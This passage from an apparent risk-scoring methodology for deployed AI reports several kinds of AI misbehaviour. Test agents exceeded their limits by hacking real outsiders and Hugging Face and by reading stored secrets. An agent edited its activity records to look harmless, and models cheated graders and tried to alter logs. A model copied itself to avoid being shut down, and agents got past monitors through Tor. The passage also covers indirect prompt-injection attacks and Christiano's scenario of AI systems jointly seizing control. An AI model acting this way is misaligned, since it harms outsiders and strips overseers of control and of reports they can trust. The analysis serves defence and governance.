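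The number of machines is also a poor measure of breadth. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the 8.5 million affected machines at less than 1% of all Windows machines, and attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity with organisations that run critical services. A more useful estimate is the share of a service that would stop, such as the share of a region's pharmacies or a country's card payments.

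### Correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a much worse shared failure. He imagines a world where AI systems do much of the work, including law enforcement and military work, and some of them have learned to seek influence. Developers may not notice, because behaving well helps such a system gain influence, so it scores as highly in training as one that simply does what people want. The automated checks for bad behaviour could have the same problem.

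Influence-seeking systems would mostly behave well as long as people could recover from their failure. Eventually, people would depend on AI so heavily that they "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". The systems would then gain more from taking control than from cooperating. They could all turn against people at the same time without communicating, since each could recognise the same opportunity.

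Christiano expects the trigger to be a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail in response, which makes the disturbance worse and puts other systems in situations unlike any in their training, so these fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. Tight coupling would speed up the cascade. Accidents in complex systems can look similar at first, but after this one people would face capable systems that still seek influence and that they probably can't remove.

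The common-cause model leaves out much of this because it assumes a fixed β and a shared cause that occurs by chance. In Christiano's scenario, systems become more likely to fail together as people depend on them more, and the failure would tend to come when people were least able to cope. Years of small, independent failures would therefore be little reassurance. Christiano adds that if people become good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

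The likelihood of this cascade depends mainly on how often training produces influence-seeking systems, and Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often it does. He sees some hope in the fact that developers adjust successful systems gradually, so they might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He also warns that any precise story of catastrophe is unlikely to come true. The research on shared errors lends some support to the cascade because it suggests that different models may struggle with the same unfamiliar situation, but it doesn't show that any model is waiting for an opportunity.

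A scorer can ask what would happen if the AI systems around a setting failed on the same day, even though no single pharmacy or power station can be scored for the collapse of a whole economy. For example, a hospital whose dosing agent fails can usually phone a pharmacist, but that may not work if the phone network, the pharmacy and the hospital's staff rota all depend on similar AI systems.

### One fix for every copy

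Uniformity also has an advantage, because one fix can reach every copy. Suppose all 1,000 pharmacies use the same agent, and a flaw in it causes ten failures a year at random times. The first failure comes after about five weeks on average. If the developer finds the flaw and updates every copy within a week, only about 0.2 more pharmacies will fail on average before the fix. If the pharmacies used 1,000 different programs, each with its own flaw, fixing one would leave the other 999 flawed, and there would still be about ten failures a year.

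This works because everyone else can learn from the first failure. It doesn't work if all the copies fail at once, as they might after a bad update. Releasing an update in stages helps by separating the failures in time. If ten pharmacies receive it on Monday and the other 990 are scheduled for Thursday, a crash on Monday leaves time to cancel the update for the rest.

The copies must also be able to receive the fix. Most of the crashed Windows computers couldn't, so a correction released in 78 minutes needed days to take full effect. A developer can easily update a model that runs on its own servers, but may have no way to reach copies that other people have downloaded. A misaligned agent might block the update. The fix can also be faulty, and the channel that delivers it then spreads the new fault to every copy. Knight Capital's staff made their trading failure worse by applying the wrong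 remedy to seven more servers.

A single fix for every copy only helps if people are also willing and able to apply it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that once people have delegated their work to an enormous number of AI systems, they may eventually be unable to reverse it, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the systems could stop them. The ability to fix every copy at once is therefore a good reason to lower the score of a pharmacy agent that its developer can update and the pharmacy's staff can do without, but not the score of a system that has taken over most of an economy.

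### Anchors for the score

The scale below combines breadth and correlation by asking how much one cause can affect at about the same time.

| Score | What one cause can affect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One deployment and few connected systems | A single clinic's booking agent |
| 2 | Several deployments, while others can take over their work | Ten pharmacies that test an update before the rest |
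| 3 | Most of one large organisation, or enough of a town's services to overload the others | A hospital chain's dosing agents |
| 4 | Most of a service in a region | The agents that switch a region's substations |
| 5 | Most of a service in a whole country or beyond | An agent that settles payments between a country's banks |

A fallback should lower the score only if it wouldn't fail for the same reason as the main system. Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar point about AI safety measures, whose combined protection depends on how correlated their failures are. If the pharmacies' backup is a second AI model that uses the same drug database, it won't help when the database is wrong. A printed dosing guide and a pharmacist who still knows how to use it would be a better backup.

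The 1,000 pharmacies should score 5 if they serve most of a country and all install updates automatically on the same night. The score might fall to 2 if they stage updates, use separate drug databases and have enough staff to work by hand, even with the same number of agents all running the same model.

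## Scoring adversarial pressure

Adversarial pressure is the effort that capable opponents put into making a system fail or exploiting its failures. The score covers only the harm that opponents add by choosing which failure happens and when.

### Random and chosen failures

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to approve invoices, and one invoice in a million contains a combination of details that makes the agent pay without checking anything. The company receives two million invoices a year, so this happens about twice a year, for about $500 each time. Even if both payments are wrong, the company loses only about $1,000. But criminals who discover the combination can put it in every invoice they send. If they submit 200 false invoices for $50,000 each over a holiday weekend, the company loses $10 million.

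The fault is the same in both cases. Part of the difference is frequency, which a ranking by stakes leaves out. The rest is severity. The criminals made each payment 100 times larger and sent 200 invoices while nobody was watching, so a loss of control they exploited cost 20,000 times as much as a random one.

More generally, a random failure does the average harm,

*H = π₁h₁ + π₂h₂ + …*,

where each *h* is the harm in one set of circumstances and each *π* is the share of random failures that happen in those circumstances. An opponent with a free choice does the largest of these harms. Suppose a substation failure costs $100 million on the ten coldest days of the year and $1 million on the other 355. A random failure then costs about $3.7 million on average, while one that an attacker times costs $100 million, or 27 times as much.

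If every failure does about the same harm, an opponent gains nothing by choosing which one to cause, so the setting should score 1 however many people attack it. A chatbot that suggests names for pets may attract thousands of pranksters, but a rude answer they provoke is no worse than one that appears by chance.

Opponents don't always want the greatest possible harm. A thief who takes over a hospital's payment agent wants money and has no reason to cut off the drug supply, although a random fault might do so. A scorer should therefore look for the worst failure that would suit a plausible opponent, which for a wartime enemy may well be the worst failure possible.

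An opponent can also make a failure harder to notice and undo, for example by deleting the backups first or striking when the only engineer who understands the system is unavailable. The scores for reversibility and correction should allow for this. Adversarial pressure also helps decide whether a setting's typical or worst severity level is the better guide. The typical level is usually good enough for a setting with no serious opponents, but not for one that a hostile army is studying.

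### Who is trying, and with what

The European Commission's code of practice includes a benchmark for non-state attackers, a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group starts with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. The scale below uses this benchmark for a score of 4.

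| Score | Most capable likely opponent | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody with much to gain from a failure | None |
| 2 | Individuals with a few days and public tools | The same as any customer |
| 3 | Criminals who attack many targets for profit | They can send material that the agent will read |
| 4 | About ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million | None at first, but they have time to gain it |
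| 5 | A state's armed forces or intelligence service | Possibly spies, suppliers or physical access |

A scorer should add a level if a likely opponent already has access to the system, because access can matter as much as money. A dismissed employee whose password still works may do more damage than ten professionals who first have to break in.

Figures for an attacker's team size and budget in euros will also go out of date as AI models do more of the attacker's work. A model with the hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra could let a small criminal gang do some of what a much larger team can do.

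### How AI agents hold up under attack

An opponent can choose when the system fails only if the attack is likely to work then. Most tests of this involve indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and the success rate per user session was 12.7%. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat, so agents that read messages from strangers are at greater risk.

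A later competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter test of success: the agent had to take the harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final answer. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call these rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But an opponent who doesn't need to hide the attack could succeed more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer gave no sign of it in only about half of those.

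The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants didn't seem to be running out of ideas. CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the results, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that real adversaries also keep adapting to their targets and defences.

Newer models are a good deal better at resisting prompt injection. Bruce Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) relays results for Claude Opus 5 and its rivals on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for the older Opus 4.5 on another Gray Swan test. The next table compares both sets of results with those expected if every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, which would make the chance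 of at least one success in *n* attempts 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Repeated attempts improve an attacker's chances, but less than they would if the attempts were independent, probably because some situations are easy to exploit and attacks on others rarely succeed. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. An average over the scenarios therefore understates the danger from an opponent who can find the weak ones and concentrate on them.

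A very low rate can also mean that the attack was too simple. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. A single fixed attack succeeded in 3.1% of cases on one benchmark and 3.6% on another. After the developers added a short written policy to the agent's instructions, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero. But Gray Swan tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario, and the attacker succeeded at least once in most of the prompt injection scenarios.

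A test in which no attack succeeds still leaves some doubt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the situations an attacker could try, up to about 2.3% of such situations could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose situations at random, so the result is weaker evidence of safety than that figure suggests. Schneier thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

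An attack can also do damage without hijacking the agent. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers 19 models, found that attackers compromised an average of 19.6% of runs. They compromised only 8.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs, but the share of its ordinary work that it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. That drop might be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a hospital's scheduling agent from working.

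Developers' own figures are hard to compare because, as VentureBeat found, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta test and disclose different things. The route of attack matters too. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, direct attacks rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

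These rates mostly measure likelihood, but they also affect how freely an opponent can choose when and where an attack succeeds. At a success rate of 0.2%, a saboteur with one chance to black out a city on the coldest night will almost certainly fail, but a fraudster who sends one message to each of 100,000 shopping agents can expect to hijack about 200. Better resistance therefore limits a well-timed attack on one target more than it limits fraud against many.

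### Opponents in different settings

Military AI faces the most determined opponents. ARI, a US policy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, warns that enemies will jam communications, feed false signals to sensors and corrupt training data. Jamming is one of the strongest reasons to let a weapon act alone, because a drone that must wait for a signal is useless when the link fails. But operators can't recall an autonomous drone while its link is jammed, so an enemy can cut off human control just before trying to deceive the drone.

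ARI also notes that a model trained on aerial images of Houston would perform worse on images of Russia or Germany. An army could run into this problem just by moving to a new country, but an enemy could also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose and attack while the model is making mistakes.

Criminals who target consumer agents have fewer resources but far more victims to choose from. Dziemian and colleagues found that 4.8% of attacks succeeded against agents that used tools for tasks such as shopping and home automation, compared with 2.5% against coding agents. Each theft may be small, since a thief often does best if the victim doesn't notice. The number of victims is counted under breadth.

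AI developers face a different danger, which is theft that could go unnoticed for months. A foreign intelligence service would probably rather copy a model than break it. Its spies might also prefer getting a job at the company to attacking it from outside, and the European Commission's definition of insider threats includes people who infiltrate an organisation for industrial espionage. A research agent with access to an advanced model's weights should therefore score 5, even though the company is civilian and the agent can't hurt anybody directly.

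A closed industrial system usually has few opponents. Suppose an AI agent controls the bleaching chemicals at a paper mill, and nobody outside the mill can send it anything. A malfunction could release poisonous gas, but few people would gain from causing one, so the setting might score 1. A power station's agent might score 2 in peacetime and 5 on the first day of a war, even if its software hasn't changed. Recording both scores is useful because engineers may not have time to rebuild the defences after the war starts.

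### Isolation from public networks

Keeping a system off public networks shuts out most casual attackers and criminals, but it can also delay fixes and limit outside scrutiny. If a technician brings updates to the paper mill on a portable drive every three months, a flaw that the developer fixes in January could remain until April. Outside researchers can't easily examine the system, so its operators may be the only people looking for faults, and they may not be experts in AI.

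Isolation is also weaker protection against a state. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems were not on the internet. Many experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it. Its makers chose the target and the kind of failure, and they had the malware show normal readings to the operators who could have stopped the damage.

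Some systems are described as isolated when they are not, as happened with the models in Irregular's misconfigured test environments. A scorer should therefore lower the adversarial pressure score for isolation only after somebody has tested it. If isolation slows updates, the scorer should count that under correction. Isolation is probably worth the delay for a mill whose process hardly changes from year to year, but less so for an agent whose developer fixes a dangerous flaw every week.

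### When the AI system is the opponent

So far, the opponents have been people, but the European Commission also counts AI models among possible insider threats, such as a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. An AI system that worked against its overseers would have several advantages over a human attacker. It would already have a login, could wait for a good moment, and might write the reports its overseers read. Isolation from public networks would give little protection against an opponent inside the network.

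People disagree about whether to assume this. Reflection's tests of Beam offer some evidence on both sides. An automated auditor gave the model 16 simulated tasks, 20 times each, and every task included an opportunity to weaken people's control over it. Beam never resisted a shutdown or undermined oversight in the scenarios designed to test for those behaviors. But in one other scenario, it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish its job, and began copying itself to an outside workspace without telling anyone. It usually acknowledged beforehand that this was not allowed, and its stated reason was to complete the task rather than to survive.

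Gray Swan found something similar when it gave Beam a hacking exercise with limits on which systems it could attack. Beam stayed within the limits in all five runs of a version it could solve that way, but broke them in four out of five runs of a version it couldn't. These samples are tiny, and a model may behave differently outside a test. Several comparison models also never tried to copy themselves, but this offers little reassurance because they only held back because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

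A system that breaks a rule to finish its task is more like the thief than the enemy army, because it is not trying to do as much harm as possible. The breach at Hugging Face shows that such behaviour can still harm outsiders. The more worrying possibility is a system that behaves well until it can gain by turning against people, as in Christiano's scenario. Copies of one model could then share aims in every setting, and good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that they would not turn.

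A scorer can score each setting twice without settling the dispute. The first score covers only human opponents. The second is the higher of that score and a score for the AI system itself, based on its assumed capability and the access it already has. The table below assumes that every setting uses the same model, which is about as capable as the criminals who score 3. The model scores 4 because it already has a login, which adds one level.

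| Setting | Main human opponent | Human opponents only | AI system included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting system in a war | Enemy armed forces | 5 | 5 |
| Research agent at a leading AI developer | Foreign intelligence service | 5 | 5 |
| Consumer shopping agent | Criminals | 3 | 4 |
| Chemical control at an isolated paper mill | Almost nobody | 1 | 4 |

In the last column, every setting has capable opponents and the scores differ by only one point, so the order depends mostly on the other criteria. If the only opponents are human, criminals have a reason to attack the shopping agent, so it might rank above the paper mill. If the AI system could also be an opponent, the mill would probably rank higher, because its agent can release poisonous gas while the shopping agent can mostly misspend money.

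If both sets of scores produce the same order, the dispute about the AI's aims doesn't affect the ranking. If the orders differ, publishing both is better than averaging them, because a sensible average would need a probability that the system is working against people, and nobody can yet defend one.

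## Scoring the chance of noticing and correcting a failure in time

The score on the last of the six criteria depends on the correction time, which runs from the start of a failure until people have stopped it. In that time, they have to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, and stop the system. A gas leak at the paper mill, for example, does far less harm if somebody closes the valve within a minute than if it continues until the morning shift arrives.

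Estimating each step separately helps because the remedies differ. A gas sensor would help the mill's night operator notice a leak sooner. The earlier warning would be less useful if the operator had to wake a manager for permission to shut down the line, and useless if the valve was stuck.

### The cost of delay

If a failure does damage at a steady rate, the estimate is

*harm = rate × (notice + decide + stop) + harm that continues afterwards*.

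Suppose an AI trading agent starts losing $10 million a minute. The firm's staff need ten minutes to notice, five to rule out an ordinary fall in the market and two to disconnect the agent. In those 17 minutes, the firm loses $170 million. Now suppose an AI research assistant at a drug company wastes $50,000 of work a day and nobody notices for 300 days. Even if the company can then switch it off immediately, it has already lost $15 million.

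The trading agent loses money 288,000 times as fast, but its total loss is only about 11 times as large. The difference may be even smaller, because the last term of the estimate is probably larger for the drug company. Most of the trading losses end when staff disconnect the agent, whereas other teams at the drug company have spent most of a year building on bad results. If they spent $200,000 a day on that work and have to throw away half of it, the company loses another $30 million.

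The estimate also shows which improvements are worth paying for. Halving the time it takes to notice a failure would save the trading firm $50 million and the drug company $7.5 million, but a faster off switch would save the drug company almost nothing. If the damage doubles every hour instead of growing steadily, cutting an hour from any of the three steps halves the damage.

### The race between correction and harm

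What matters most for the score is the chance that people correct a failure before it does serious harm. Both the correction time and the time to serious harm (the basis of the speed score) vary from one failure to the next. A simple assumption is that both follow an exponential distribution, which means that an event that hasn't happened yet is always equally likely to happen in the next minute. If *C* is the average correction time and *T* is the average time to serious harm, the chance that correction comes first is

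*T / (T + C)*.

If correction takes 20 minutes on average and serious harm takes 60, the chance of correcting the failure in time is 60/80, or 75%. Cutting the average correction time to five minutes raises the chance to 60/65, or about 92%. Slowing the harm to an average of four hours also raises it to about 92%, even if correction still takes 20 minutes.

The formula is only a rough guide, because real times may not vary as it assumes. If a pipe always bursts 15 minutes after an agent raises the pressure, and engineers always need 20 minutes to lower it, they will never prevent a burst, even though the formula gives them a 43% chance.

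It also assumes that somebody notices every failure eventually. If one failure in five stays hidden until the harm is done, the faster team's chance of correcting a failure in time drops from 92% to 74%, slightly below the slower team's chance when that team notices every failure. A company that already responds quickly may gain more from finding out what its alarms miss than from adding people to the night shift.

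The two times can also depend on each other. A misaligned system might behave well until it could do a lot of damage quickly, so the failures that leave people the least time would also be the hardest to notice. The chance of correcting a failure in time would then be lower than an estimate based on the average times.

### Where small errors are safe

People can take longer to correct a failure if no single mistake does much harm. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. For example, a parcel company's chatbot might give wrong answers about a new customs form for a week before its developers retrain it, and the company would lose very little.

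Christiano also gives a formal version. Let *ρ* be the largest difference that any one decision can make, and *k* the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. The product *ρk* is then the total damage it can do before retraining. The aim is that after *N* decisions, the system has done worse than a fully aligned one by no more than a constant multiple of

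*ρk√N*.

This limit grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so making four times as many decisions doubles it and halves the limit on the average loss per decision.

Suppose the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day, the worst possible answer costs $5, and its developers retrain it every week. It then answers 70,000 questions between retrainings, so *ρk* is 5 × 70,000, or $350,000. A large parcel company could absorb that loss. A substation agent that can do $100 million of damage with one command has a *ρk* of at least $100 million, however often its developers retrain it. *ρk* resembles the first term of the harm estimate, but it assumes that damage occurs at the worst possible rate and that retraining is how developers stop it.

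The argument works only if retraining corrects the errors, and Christiano's proof assumes a perfect training objective. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes a case where the objective was flawed. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the setup to get the original, copied it exactly and earned a reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the breach. More training made the cheating more common because the automated grader scored it as success.

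Feedback can also come too late. Christiano acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later, although he doesn't think this changes the basic picture. The delay still matters for a ranking because it makes *k* very large. An AI system that advises young people on pensions could make small mistakes for 30 years before its first client retires.

A low-stakes setting can still go badly wrong gradually. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, things could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". Limiting the size of each decision gives people more time to correct a failure, but that helps little if they can't tell which decisions are bad.

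Finally, the definition of low stakes excludes settings where AI systems could together corrupt their own training or seize resources before anyone can retrain them. A setting where an agent writes short pieces of code would need a much worse score if somebody started using that code in the software that trains the agent's successor, even if each piece stayed just as short.

### How long the failures of 2026 lasted

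Published timelines of real failures are a useful check on estimates of correction time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. In ten of those runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* dates the disclosure to 4 August.

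OpenAI's report covers a longer series of events. An internal server was supposed to supply software packages to agents in training and in hacking tests, but the agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some eventually broke into Hugging Face, which gives its own account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Failure | Began | Noticed | Contained | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
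| AISI's test agents act against outsiders | 25 July | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | 4 August |
| OpenAI's agents leave each other messages on the package server | 12 May | About 26 May, by one team | 20 July | By 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents take over the package server | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | By 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | A few days later by Hugging Face; 20 July by OpenAI | By 16 July at Hugging Face; from 19 July at OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
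| OpenAI's agents gain control of some of its cloud systems | 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | From 17:37 UTC the same day | By 26 August |

The slowest step varied. AISI took up to three days to notice and then less than an hour to stop every run. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its package server within about a day, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The company took the server offline eight days later, after the agents had sent it so many requests that it stopped working. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

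On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. During that time, the agents read 956 secrets from a store of the company's passwords and keys. One agent also solved its original exercise three minutes before the responders began to shut the tests down.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but says this is clearer in hindsight.

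AISI's quick response was also partly due to luck. Its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosted the software project. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, so an agent that stayed on ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

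The table leaves out every failure that nobody noticed. Suppose people discover half of all failures within a day and never discover the rest. Published timelines would then show an average time to discovery of less than a day, even though half of all failures were never discovered. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed. OpenAI found much of the earlier misbehaviour only when it reviewed records of millions of runs after the breach.

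These failures also occurred at two organisations that test AI and have security teams. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece, cites a report from Anthropic that its models took several unintended actions during regular use. An ordinary business that uses such models may have nobody watching for Tor traffic, so it could easily take longer to notice and correct a failure.

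### What hides a failure

People notice a failure soonest when they can check the system's output against the facts. If a chatbot says a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, the customer knows by Wednesday whether it was right. In other settings, nobody ever learns the right answer. Suppose an AI system advises judges on which defendants to hold in jail before trial. The court finds out when someone it released commits a crime, but it can't find out whether someone it held would have committed one. The system could therefore wrongly recommend jail for thousands of people and still appear accurate.

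A failure can also look like normal work. The alert on 27 June concerned agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scanning to a test of hacking ability, where agents are supposed to hack, so the alert seemed to have an innocent explanation. The intruders at Hugging Face were also inconspicuous. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, and an intruder that breaks nothing sets off fewer alarms.

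People who trust a machine's output too readily, a tendency called *automation bias*, can miss even obvious errors because they have stopped looking for them. Suppose a hospital pharmacist must approve each of the 200 doses an AI agent suggests every working day, and one dose in 10,000 is dangerous. The pharmacist will see a dangerous dose about once every ten weeks. After a year of almost perfect suggestions, few people would read the next one as carefully as the first, so a scorer shouldn't assume that a person who approves every dose will catch the rare mistake.

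An agent may try to hide a failure by changing the records of what it did. When people challenged AISI's agent over the malicious code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Models in OpenAI's tests sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their activity to convince the automated grader that they hadn't cheated. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. These cases are a good reason to give credit for monitoring only if it uses records that the agent can't change.

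A classified setting should get a worse score than a similar public one, unless some outside body can compare incidents across programmes, because secrecy can stop institutions from sharing what they find. Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files and got in touch, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. If both had been running classified programmes, they might not have been free to tell each other.

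### Deciding when to stop

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 AI tasks a month, of which 100 go seriously wrong. Its monitor catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or 999 tasks. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, about one in 12, are real. Staff who dismiss an alert will be right more than nine times in ten, so they will soon get used to dismissing them.

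But pausing may still be the better rule. If a pause costs $1,000 and an uncorrected failure costs $1 million, pausing for all 1,094 alerts costs about $1.1 million and prevents up to $95 million of damage. Pausing for every alert is worthwhile if an uncorrected failure costs at least 12 times as much as a pause. Failures of a substation agent would almost certainly meet that threshold, but those of a parcel chatbot might not.

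OpenAI has adopted such a rule. Its monitors examine models' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

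OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company already knew what to look for when it improved its methods. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the staff on call did not do so in June. The half-hour limit on the decision may therefore matter more than the better monitor.

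Eurasia Review proposes a similar burden of proof for military systems. If records are missing or unreliable, commanders should treat control as unverified and reduce what the system may do, even without proof that it has done anything dangerous. The main objection is that an enemy could then disable a system by interfering with its records. The rule is safer for a logistics agent than for a missile defence system, where a pause could lead to deaths.

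Investigators may also need a long time to understand what has happened. Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. An organisation that expects AI to help in an emergency should check beforehand that it will.

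### Thresholds for an emergency

An engineer may have the authority to stop one agent but not to declare an emergency across a company or a country. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends well-defined protocols and regular exercises, and warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem.

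OpenAI's report suggests that at least part of the gap remained a year later. The company says it is developing escalation triggers based on how severe a model's behaviour is, and plans to clarify who may stop a system, isolate it or approve its return to service.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has proposed warning levels for the whole field. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) list seven indicators, or kinds of behaviour to watch for, including deception, manipulation, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The warning level depends on where these behaviours have appeared and how often.

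| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm |
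| 5 | Control mechanisms have broken down, corrections don't work, and there is harm on a large scale with few ways to contain it |

The levels could help governments follow a gradual change, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think is the most likely form of the problem. But the levels would be hard to use as an emergency threshold. AISI's incident happened in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the agent also deceived people, tried to manipulate a maintainer, set up accounts without permission and disguised what it had done, which suggests level 4. It is unclear from the summary whether level 4 requires all of its signs or only one.

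The level also depends on which failures people notice. A country with poor monitoring could remain at level 1 while failures in its hospitals and banks went undetected. A low level is therefore weak evidence that a particular setting is safe and should not improve that setting's score.

A hospital or power company could write more precise thresholds for its own systems. For example, a hospital might decide that any nurse can pause the dosing agent after one unexplained change of dose, and that every ward switches to paper after two in a day. These numbers would be partly arbitrary, but a nurse on a night shift could apply them without calling a meeting.

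### What keeps people from stopping a system

Ordering a system to stop achieves little if its work continues elsewhere. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator withdraws the system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, so the operator believes the failure is over. But a second agent, to which the system delegated part of the work, is still issuing changes through a separate service, and the shipments are still moving.

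In both real cases, agents also used what earlier agents had left behind. One of AISI's agents left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, agents running a different model found stored keys and code from the earlier attack and used them to become administrators again on 19 July. Responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 sections of the package server that agents had used for messages. Ending a run stops the agent, but what it left behind may still work, so the measured correction time should run until people have found and removed it.

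Dependence on an AI can also make people hesitate to turn it off, as in a hospital that can no longer schedule surgery by hand. Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise essential work without the AI. Such drills are more persuasive evidence of readiness than a written fallback plan, because they show how long switching to manual work takes and who no longer knows how to do the job.

Unclear authority adds another delay. The night operator at the paper mill may know which valve to close and still wait for a manager, because an unnecessary shutdown would ruin a day's production. A scorer should ask who last stopped the system, how long it took and whether anyone got into trouble for it. If nobody has ever stopped it, the scorer should make a cautious estimate.

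When harm comes faster than people can act, limits have to be in place beforehand. A relay at a substation can cut the power in a fraction of a second, but only because engineers have already decided when it should. This counts as correction only if the agent can't change the relay's settings.

### Anchors for the score

The scale below uses the same time limits as the speed scale but in the opposite order, so a higher score again means higher stakes.

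| Score | Correction time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than a minute | An independent relay overrides a substation agent |
| 2 | A minute to an hour | An engineer stops the online shop's agent after 20 minutes |
| 3 | An hour to a day | Nobody closes the paper mill's valve until the morning shift |
| 4 | A day to a month | AISI's test agents act against outsiders for up to three days |
| 5 | More than a month, or never | OpenAI's agents exchange messages from May to July |

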